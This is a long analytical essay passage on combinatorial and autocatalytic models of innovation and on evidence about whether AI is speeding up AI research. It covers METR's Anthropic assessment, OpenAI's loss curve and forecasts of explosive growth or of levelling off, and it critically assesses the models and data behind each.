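Jones was disappointed that combinations play so small a part in Weitzman's result and looked for a model in which they matter more. In this model an idea is a recipe, and $N$ ingredients make $2^N$ recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out. Most are bad, and Jones recalls the economist George Akerlof comparing them to "chicken ice cream". Each recipe has a random quality, and only the best one found so far matters.

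After $K$ recipes have been tried, the next one has about a $1/K$ chance of beating the record. The size of the improvement depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good recipes become rare. If quality follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the best of $K$ recipes improves only with the logarithm of $K$. But $N$ ingredients can make $2^N$ recipes, and the logarithm of $2^N$ is proportional to $N$, so the best recipe improves linearly with the number of ingredients. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million and makes the best recipe roughly twice as good.

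The quality of the best recipe therefore grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients researchers have evaluated. Jones assumes that this number grows exponentially because the research workforce does. If the workforce were constant and each researcher evaluated a fixed number of new ingredients a year, the best recipe would improve linearly. The model can support either the exponential view or the steady one, and the number of recipes grows enormously in both cases.

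The result also depends on the tail. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially at a rate $g$, then:

| Distribution of recipe quality | Long-run growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|
| Gompertz (extremely thin tail) | Linear |
| Normal | Exponential, at half of $g$ |
| Exponential | Exponential, at $g$ |
| Lognormal | Faster than exponential |
| Pareto (thick tail) | Faster still |

Even the Pareto case is only an exponential of an exponential, so it stays finite.

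Nobody can observe the quality of all possible ideas, so Jones tests the model indirectly. If the distribution of idea quality has a thick tail, improvements are large enough that a constant number each year produces exponential progress, whereas with a thin tail they are small and their number has to keep rising. An earlier model by Samuel Kortum used a thick tail, which fit the data of the time because American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Patenting has risen sharply since then. A measure of breakthrough patents, based on how new their text was and how closely later patents resembled it, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

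Jones takes this as support for thin tails, but the support is fairly weak. The number of breakthrough patents was roughly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, partly because of computing. Legal changes also made patents harder to compare across periods than within one. Jones also cites the growth in academic publications, which assumes that the number of papers tracks the number of valuable ideas.

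The model also requires researchers to find the best recipes among a huge number, since adding one ingredient to a list of 100 creates another $2^{100}$ recipes. Jones replies that people can dismiss chicken ice cream at once, just as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. That is plausible for obviously bad recipes, but then much depends on how well people judge ideas before testing them.

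### AI as a guide to promising combinations

AI could make the most difference in choosing which ideas to combine. *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, models it as a tool for predicting which combinations have the highest potential. Their *AI in Science* (2025) develops the argument and divides research into finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. In their example, a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein combines existing knowledge to decide what kind of molecule might work. AI then proposes candidates, and a laboratory tests them.

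If there are $A$ existing ideas, the team could in principle search $2^A - 1$ combinations. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it can effectively search only

$$J = \frac{(2^A)^{\phi} - 1}{\phi}$$

The exponent $\phi$, which is different from the $\phi$ in the idea production function, sets how much the effective search $J$ grows with the number of possible combinations. The model uses the limit in which $\phi$ goes to zero, where $J$ equals $A\ln 2$ and $A$ is the number of ideas. Twenty ideas then give about a million combinations but an effective search of only about 14. The chance of finding a usable idea is roughly proportional to $A$, and AI can raise that chance by pointing the team to better combinations.

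The result is Romer's equation, in which a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth and better search raises the growth rate. Agrawal and colleagues chose their assumptions to produce this result. They note that explosive growth is "trivial to produce" in models of this kind and rule it out as a matter of discipline. If AI kept $\phi$ even slightly above zero, $J$ would grow exponentially with the number of ideas, and growth would again be explosive. With $\phi = 0.1$, 100 ideas would give an effective search of about 10,000 combinations instead of 69. The model therefore shows how AI could speed up discovery, but not that the speed-up would stay moderate.

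They also expect human judgment to remain important for choosing where to look and recognising a good answer. Productivity in their model is the product of the four stages, so a failure at any one limits overall productivity. If a team already finds a usable idea half the time, perfect guidance at that stage could at most double its output.

The other models don't include AI, but its effects can be represented by changing their parameters. In the example from Steel and colleagues, AI might double $P$, the overall success rate, which would cut the mean time to explosion from 242 units to 121. Doubling $\alpha$ instead, which favours larger combinations, would cut it to 89. Either change would bring the explosion forward without altering the shape of the curve. In the model by Solé and colleagues with exponential ageing, if AI kept old inventions useful for twice as long, the final rate of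 invention would quadruple, but growth would still end up linear.

In Weitzman's model, an AI that proposes ideas without helping to test them only lengthens the queue of untested ideas. In Jones's model, letting each researcher evaluate twice as many ingredients would speed up progress for a while, but AI could change the long-run growth rate only by making total research effort grow faster.

AI might also change which ideas people combine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between safe combinations of similar ideas and risky combinations of distant ones. In the model, AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so a successful firm keeps its lead for a shorter time. As firms automate more research tasks, they first combine more distant ideas and then closer ones, until the distance falls to zero at full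 automation.

That last result follows from an assumption. Bazzichi and colleagues measure the power of AI in research by a formula that contains $(1-a)^{1-\kappa}$, where $a$ is the share of tasks that AI performs and $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. When $a$ reaches 1, the formula gives zero however capable the AI is. They justify this by citing the risk that AI systems will favour well-studied areas and lead many firms to the same ideas. Those are reasonable concerns about heavy automation, but they do not imply that fully automated research would produce nothing new.

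### Fitting the models to history

To test their equation, Koppl and colleagues capped combinations at four goods and set the parameters so that the model matched world output from AD 1 to 2015. The model reproduces the long stretch of slow growth and the take-off around the Industrial Revolution. They argue that the take-off can therefore be explained without a special cause, such as British institutions or Protestant religion.

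The match is less impressive than it looks, because population, one of the model's inputs, rose sharply at about the same time as output, which makes some of the fit automatic. The model also starts with only 50 or 88 kinds of goods in AD 1, although Steel and colleagues estimate that perhaps thousands of kinds of tools already existed 3,000 years earlier. They also acknowledge that an ordinary growth model could produce the same curve if mass production and international trade had raised the rate of innovation over a century or two.

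Attempts to predict when growth will become infinite have gone badly. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the world's population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They meant the fit seriously, though the exact day was a joke. The hyperbola requires the population's growth rate to keep rising, but that rate has been falling since about 1970. Solé and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to American patents since 1980 and found a singularity in 2027. Their curve requires the total number of patents to grow about twelvefold between 2010 and 2026. At the 2019 pace, sixteen years would add about 6 million patents to a total that was already several million, which is far less than a twelvefold increase.

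*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) explains why predicted dates for a singularity are unreliable. The estimate changes with the last year of data. Using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne would have expected the singularity in 300 years and Napoleon in 30. The models also reach infinity only if they treat time as continuous. Growth in separate steps can be extremely fast, but it is finite at every step. Because the models leave out external limits, they cannot be used to predict when growth will slow.

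Researchers have fitted several growth laws to the same patent records. Solé and colleagues found that the yearly number of patents rose in proportion to the total so far during the Industrial Revolution, to roughly the square root of that total for most of the twentieth century, and to roughly its square after 1980. Bellina and colleagues fitted a single exponential to the total from 1900 onwards. Neither result shows that combination caused the growth, since changes in patent law or research spending could produce similar curves.

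A better test would trace the descendants of individual inventions. In Steel and colleagues' simulations, a few items had a great many descendants and most had few, following a power law. They proposed looking for the same pattern in patent records, where each patent cites the ones it builds on. A clear mismatch would count against the model, but a match would not prove it, because other processes also produce power laws.

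Bellina and colleagues found that until 1980 the number of distinct codes the patent office used to classify technologies grew linearly, while the number of patents grew exponentially. They explain this by treating patents as combinations of codes. If each new code multiplies the number of possible patents by a constant factor, a steady supply of codes produces exponential growth in patents without a singularity. The codes are an imperfect count of ingredients because they depend partly on how the office chooses to classify inventions. But in the explosive models, growth depends on new inventions becoming ingredients for later ones. If most patents only rearrange existing technologies, patents can multiply while the knowledge behind them grows at a steady pace.

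## The view that AI researchers will speed up research itself

In Jones's model of recipes, AI could raise the long-run growth rate only by making research effort grow faster. Many people who build AI, and some economists, expect it to do that. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as it has chips for. If those copies improve their own software, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which can improve the software again.

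I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### The condition for acceleration

With an exponent $\lambda$ on research effort, the idea production function becomes

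$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

If researchers duplicate one another's work, $\lambda$ is below 1, and twice the effort yields less than twice as many ideas. Now suppose that AI makes effort rise in proportion to technology, so that $R = cA$ for some constant $c$. Substituting this and dividing by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda + \phi - 1}$$

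This is Ord's equation with $r = \lambda + \phi$, so growth accelerates only if $\lambda + \phi$ is greater than 1.

If $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\phi = 0.2$, then when technology doubles, so does effort, which multiplies the yearly addition to the stock of ideas by $2^{0.6}$, or 1.52. The larger stock multiplies it by another $2^{0.2}$, or 1.15. The yearly addition is then 1.74 times as large, but the stock is twice as large, so the percentage growth rate falls by 13%. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.5$, the yearly addition becomes 2.46 times as large and the growth rate rises by 23%.

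For a stock of 100 that initially grows by 5% a year, the results are:

| Year | $\lambda + \phi = 0.8$ | $\lambda + \phi = 1$ | $\lambda + \phi = 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 305, growing 4% a year | 349, growing 5% | 479, growing 8% |
| 50 | 759, growing 3.3% | 1,220, growing 5% | about 10,200, growing 20% |
| 60 | 1,050, growing 3.1% | 2,010, growing 5% | about 215,000, growing 50% |

The last column reaches infinity in year 67. In the 0.8 column, growth keeps slowing even though AI supplies more research effort every year, so automating research is not enough to cause an explosion.

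Effort need not rise in exact proportion to technology. If it rises as $A^s$, and $\phi$ is below 1, the condition becomes

$$s \times \frac{\lambda}{1 - \phi} > 1$$

The fraction is the return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when effort rises by 1%. It is 0.75 in the first example and 1.6 in the second. Economists can estimate it without knowing $\lambda$ or $\phi$ separately, because under steady growth it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

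### The case for explosive growth

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In a later passage quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, Charles Jones suggested that growth could speed up if AI began to innovate by itself, because it would no longer depend on the number of good human researchers. He considered growth of 10% a year as a thought experiment, but has since put more weight on bottlenecks. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise GDP by at most 0.9% over ten years. He left out any effect on the process of science because he judged large advances of that kind unlikely within a decade, so his estimate does not test whether AI would speed up growth by speeding up research.

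Most people who expect an explosion expect it to begin in software, where researchers can test ideas without building a factory or running a clinical trial. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways this workforce can grow. More capable systems can do a larger share of research tasks. More efficient systems do more work per chip on the tasks AI already performs, which has the same effect as adding automated researchers.

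In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one. This estimate assumes that AI can already do all of AI research. It also depends on their guesses about how much full automation speeds up research at the start, the return to further research, and how far software is from its physical limits.

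In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to the rest of the economy. Progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

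In their review of the economics of AI, Trammell and Korinek write that automating research speeds up the transformation but may not cause it, while automating production, so that machines can build more machines, raises growth dramatically by itself.

### How close software is to the threshold

According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put $\phi$ below 1 for software. Existing knowledge alone therefore cannot make software progress accelerate, and AI has to add research effort.

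Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether it adds enough, starting with the return to research. Each year, AI developers need about a third as much computation to reach a given level of capability, so the efficiency of their software roughly triples. Their staff and stock of chips have also roughly tripled each year. The return is therefore about $\ln 3/\ln 3$, or 1, which puts software at the threshold if effort rises in proportion to efficiency.

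Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much effort does rise, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9%, so the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

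The inputs are too uncertain to place software firmly below the threshold. One estimate in their own survey is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. In their formula, this would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the requirement from 15% to about 7% per point, which the present 9% would exceed. It is also possible that total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, in which case the same progress implies a lower return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

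The whole economy looks much further from the threshold. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4% a year. Productivity has grown by 1 to 2% a year over that time. The return is therefore between a quarter and a half, so effort would have to rise by 2 to 4% for every 1% improvement in technology. Better software alone seems unlikely to raise effort that much, which is why economic feedback matters so much in Davidson and colleagues' model.

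An acceleration in software could also end early or stay confined to software. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computation. If AI eliminated the computation needed for one step and left the other unchanged, overall efficiency would double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, while its usefulness elsewhere might grow more slowly.

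Ord describes a longer path, in which growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, each new generation of AI takes less time to build, and the growth rate climbs. But that time cannot shrink to zero, so growth settles into a much faster exponential, at the pace of machine research, until it approaches the limits of the technology. So even if AI does take over research, growth might be faster than exponential only during the transition.

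### Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled

AI research is the best place to look for the feedback, because AI companies use their own systems heavily and can test software changes quickly. The most detailed study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

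Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, so part of the speed-up could reflect how well Anthropic's models happen to do on particular benchmarks.

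A steady rise in the ECI already requires exponential improvement in software and computing power, because each tripling adds about the same number of points. Doubling the slope therefore means the exponential growth rate has doubled. But this does not show that $\lambda + \phi$ exceeds 1, because a large new source of research effort raises the growth rate for a while even when the sum is below 1. A growth rate that kept rising while spending on people and chips stayed constant would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

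METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but warned that this figure was very uncertain and that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot properly check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger gain for researchers:

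1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute keeps to its old trend, methods must improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten.

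Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. A naive extrapolation by Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, puts superintelligence within a year if the speed-up keeps compounding. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

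The second step assumes that Anthropic did not increase its experimental compute beyond the old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. In Tadepalli's main example, software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

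Anthropic would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its progress through labour alone. If it also doubled its research compute, twice the labour would be enough. After allowing for purchases of compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. However, training compute is only part of the compute a laboratory uses.

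In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that a new training method, rather than help from AI, may explain why AI models began improving faster. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems through long chains of reasoning. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

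Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise dates the earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Companies have given this setting little attention in recent training, so faster progress may be partly limited to the kinds of task they train for.

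If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new, steeper slope. If AI is driving the improvement, the slope should keep getting steeper. One year of data is not enough to tell which is happening, but the result surprised some informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He adds that the public models' scores alone could still reflect a single jump, while those of the unreleased models make continuing acceleration more plausible.

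### OpenAI's falling loss

The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

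Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

The ratio of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was released nearly three years earlier. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, gw argues, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had become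 available in the meantime.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the underlying pace. That is a third of the recent rate, so added compute could account for much of the break. Measuring how much would require knowing how much compute each model used and comparing the losses with what scaling laws predict. If the fall continued at the new rate after OpenAI had used up its backlog, that would be much stronger evidence of feedback.

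Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. The sample of code was also small.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The opposite seems to have happened since, as OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break that broader capability indices have not shown. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, such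 as longer reasoning. The sevenfold figure therefore describes one stage of training at one company and does not mean that AI research as a whole has sped up sevenfold.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan finds loss useful for research because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but shares the concern about what loss leaves out.

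### Google DeepMind's mixed reports

In October, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

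In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements may both be true, because the index can stay steady while AI contributes more if each improvement also takes more work, and because the interview came after two further model releases. But Kavukcuoglu didn't estimate the size of AI's contribution, so the October figures are the better evidence.

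The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, far more than the increase in the pace of progress. They suggest that a company randomly assign its teams different amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want to know what share of research spending goes to running AI systems, but they found no public data on this.

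## The view that growth will level off

Even people who expect AI to speed up research don't expect the speed-up to last forever, because energy, chips and people's time are limited. People disagree about when these limits will start to matter. Bellina and colleagues showed that a hyperbola fitted to past data can't be used to predict this, so forecasters who expect a slowdown look for its first signs in the data. Price put the turning point for rich countries in the late twentieth century, and several recent forecasters put one at about the present.

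### A bell curve through human history

Modis (2025), a physicist turned forecaster, argues in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* that the complexity of human society has peaked and will soon decline. He uses "complexity" to mean how hard the whole human system is to describe, which is broader than the complexity of technologies. He estimates complexity from the dates of major turning points in history, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago.

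He collected 128 such milestones. Most came from lists by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, ChatGPT, and Modis himself with a colleague. Many milestones fall close together, so he grouped them into 14 clusters and gave each an average date. One cluster combines nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the transistor.

Modis reasons that an event is more important if it adds more complexity, or if more time passes before the next great event. He therefore defines importance as complexity added multiplied by the years until the next milestone. Since all 14 are among the most important events in history, he treats them as equally important. The complexity that milestone $i$ adds is then

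$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where $I$ is the shared importance and $\Delta T_i$ is the number of years until the next milestone. The units are arbitrary, so $I$ can be set to 1. Modis dates the Internet to 1995 and AI to 2023, which is 28 years later, so the Internet added 1/28, or about 0.036. This is the highest value so far:

| Milestone | Date | Years until the next | Complexity added |
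|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | not yet known | not yet known |

Modis then fits a bell curve to the 13 known values. Additions to a logistic stock follow the same curve, except that here the horizontal axis shows the number of the milestone, not the year. The peak comes at 13.75, between the Internet (number 13) and AI (number 14). For AI the curve gives 0.035, and 1/0.035 is about 29 years, so the next comparable milestone should arrive around 2052. When he uses only the 56 events that appear at least twice in his data, the date is 2050. He suggests that this milestone might combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology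 and quantum computing. The one after that would follow between 2085 and 2092.

Modis expects a bell shape because of an analogy with physics. Entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, rises until it reaches a maximum. Complexity, in the sense of how hard the system is to describe, rises and then falls as disorder increases. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the start (cream on top) and the end (an even mixture) are easy to describe, but the swirls in between are not. The analogy works best for a closed system, and Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, accepts that his milestones describe the history of an open one. The Earth constantly receives energy from the sun, so the physics does not imply that the peak will fall in this century.

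### How much the milestones can show

All 13 values lie on the rising side of the curve. The evidence for a peak is that the rise has become less steep. The amount of added complexity more than doubled from the Renaissance to the industrial revolution and again from there to modern physics, then rose by 25% and then by 57%. So only the last two increases suggest a slowdown, and the second is a partial recovery from the first.

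The peak also moves when new data arrive. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, fitted the same kind of curve to 28 milestones since the Big Bang. That curve peaked around 1990, just before the last milestone in 1995, and predicted the next one around 2033. Modis now dates that milestone, AI, to 2023. With AI included, the peak falls roughly three quarters of the way from 1995 to 2023, or around 2016. One extra milestone has moved the peak by about 26 years, and it is still near the end of the data.

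The timing is also awkward because Modis later dated a great milestone to 2023. In the *Links* paper, which first appeared in 2022, he had taken the absence of any such milestone in the previous 25 years as a sign that the curve was holding.

Modis also fitted what he calls an exponential, which predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The actual gap was 28 years, closer to the 38 predicted by the bell curve than to the 13 predicted by this alternative. But the alternative is exponential only when plotted against milestone number. Each gap is about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. Measured in years, this is hyperbolic growth with a singularity in the early 2020s. The failed forecast is therefore evidence against that singularity, but it doesn't test ordinary exponential growth.

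The statistics from 2002 are also weaker than they look. Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential. These figures measure how often chance alone would produce a fit at least as poor, so 30% is no reason to reject the exponential. A direct comparison favours the logistic curve, but it depends on the error bars for the last hundred years, where the curves differ most. Modis set those error bars arbitrarily because he had only one event for each milestone in that period.

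The assumption of equal importance matters even more. If the Internet was half as important as the other milestones, it added 0.018, less than the transistor's cluster, and the peak came in the 1950s. If it was twice as important, it added 0.071 and there is no slowdown. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, defends the assumption as a simplification, arguing that he chose each event because it transformed what came after. This is a good reason to think that all of the events were important, but not that they were equally important to within a factor of two.

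How Modis groups events has a similar effect. The AI milestone also includes big data and social media. If he had counted social media as a separate milestone in, say, 2009, there would be two gaps of 14 years instead of one of 28, and the curve would still be climbing steeply. When someone once told him that Facebook belonged on the list, he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years. He conceded that people's better memory for recent events could by itself explain why milestones seem to crowd together.

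He replies that the most important events are unlikely to be forgotten, and that the fit depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. He also found that leaving out several early milestones would barely change the curve. These points answer the worry about lost milestones in prehistory, but they also mean that a curve with three adjustable parameters rests on about five gaps between milestones. The agreement between the full list and the 56 major events adds little support, since the major events are part of the full list and largely determine its dates.

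These recent gaps have the fewest independent sources. Of the lists that Modis kept from 2002, only Sagan's and his own covered the twentieth century, and Sagan wrote before the web existed. Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only four scientists, two of them laureates, suggested new events, one or two each. ChatGPT supplied 25 milestones, which Modis checked and edited, but these are probably biased towards recent events, as people's choices are.

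The formula also doesn't fully support the conclusion. $\Delta C$ is the complexity that a milestone adds, so if the additions get smaller, total complexity still grows, but more slowly. In 2002 Modis concluded that complexity's rate of change would decline. In later papers he defines complexity as the rate at which entropy grows. Under that definition, the same numbers measure complexity itself, so smaller numbers mean that complexity is falling. If the numbers instead measure added complexity, as in 2002, their peak is the halfway point of an S-curve, and total complexity would roughly double before levelling off.

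As supporting evidence, Modis notes that the yearly increase in the world's population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak of his complexity curve. A newborn takes roughly that long to start contributing to society. But any two bell curves will line up if one can choose the delay, and Modis himself says the match does not prove a causal link.

The model makes a testable prediction. The top of the fitted curve is 0.038, which means that milestones should never come less than about 26 years apart, so nothing as important as the Internet or AI should arrive before the late 2040s. Testing this is difficult because someone has to decide which events count. In his 2026 paper, Modis calls the method a heuristic and says it remains an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. That describes the evidence more fairly than the claim that the peak has passed.

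### A ceiling on the rate of discovery

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, starts from the forces that might speed research up or slow it down. Let $q$ be the stock of knowledge and $v = dq/dt$ the rate at which it grows. Dolgonosov's equation describes how that rate changes:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = av^2(1 - bv) - cv$$

The term $av^2$ represents knowledge helping to create more knowledge. Chemists call a reaction autocatalytic if its own product speeds it up, which explains the title. If this were the only term, the rate would become infinite at a finite date.

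The factor $(1 - bv)$ acts as a brake, because faster research needs more energy, money and people and does more damage to the environment. When $v$ reaches $1/b$, the factor reduces the first term to zero.

The last term, $cv$, stands for losses. Some knowledge becomes obsolete or never gets used, and some disappears among unreliable information that people must spend time filtering out.

Dividing the equation by $v$ shows that the rate rises only while $av(1 - bv)$ is greater than $c$. The left side is small when research is slow, because there is little new knowledge to build on, and small again when $v$ is close to $1/b$. It is largest halfway between, at $v = 1/(2b)$, where it equals $a/(4b)$. If $c$ is larger than that, research slows down whatever its current pace. This is why the outcome depends on whether $bc/a$ is above or below one quarter:

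| Value of $bc/a$ | What happens to the rate of discovery |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | It settles on a plateau below $1/b$, unless it starts under a minimum level, in which case it falls to zero |
| Exactly 1/4 | It falls to $1/(2b)$ if it starts above that level, and to zero if it starts below |
| Above 1/4 | It falls to zero from any starting point |

Even in the best case, only the rate at which knowledge accumulates levels off, so the stock of knowledge keeps growing in a straight line without any ceiling. Dolgonosov's plateau therefore leads to the same steady growth that Kang and colleagues claimed to find in citation networks, while Price's S-curve limits the stock itself.

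Dolgonosov tests the equation on patent applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets an inventor seek protection in many countries with one application. Filings rose steeply after 1998 and levelled off around 2020 at a little under 300,000 a year. He sets $1/b$ at 300,000 a year, $bc/a$ at 0.04 and the starting rate at 15,000 a year in 1900. He gets $c$, 1% a year, by assuming that technologies last about a century rather than by fitting it to the data.

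His published curve follows the filings well, but it doesn't solve his equation. His formula for how long growth takes contains the factor $1/(2\mu)$, where $\mu = bc/a$, but integrating the equation gives $1/\mu$. This error makes growth look almost twice as fast. With the same parameters, the equation gives about 27,000 applications in 2025, a tenth of the true number, and doesn't reach 150,000 until the 2090s. Other parameters might fit better, but the published match is not evidence for the model.

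The parameters imply that patenting would die out below about 12,500 applications a year. The assumed starting rate is only slightly higher, so a small reduction in it would turn the model's growth into decline. That rate is for a date 78 years before the first PCT application. Dolgonosov means it to represent the knowledge that existed before the records began, but no count from that period can confirm it.

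### International filings have stalled, total filings have not

International patent filings have levelled off since 2020. According to the *PCT Yearly Review 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, inventors filed 275,900 applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) in 2025, 0.7% more than the year before. Filings grew by between 1.4% and 11% every year from 2011 to 2020, but by an average of 0.1% a year from 2020 to 2025.

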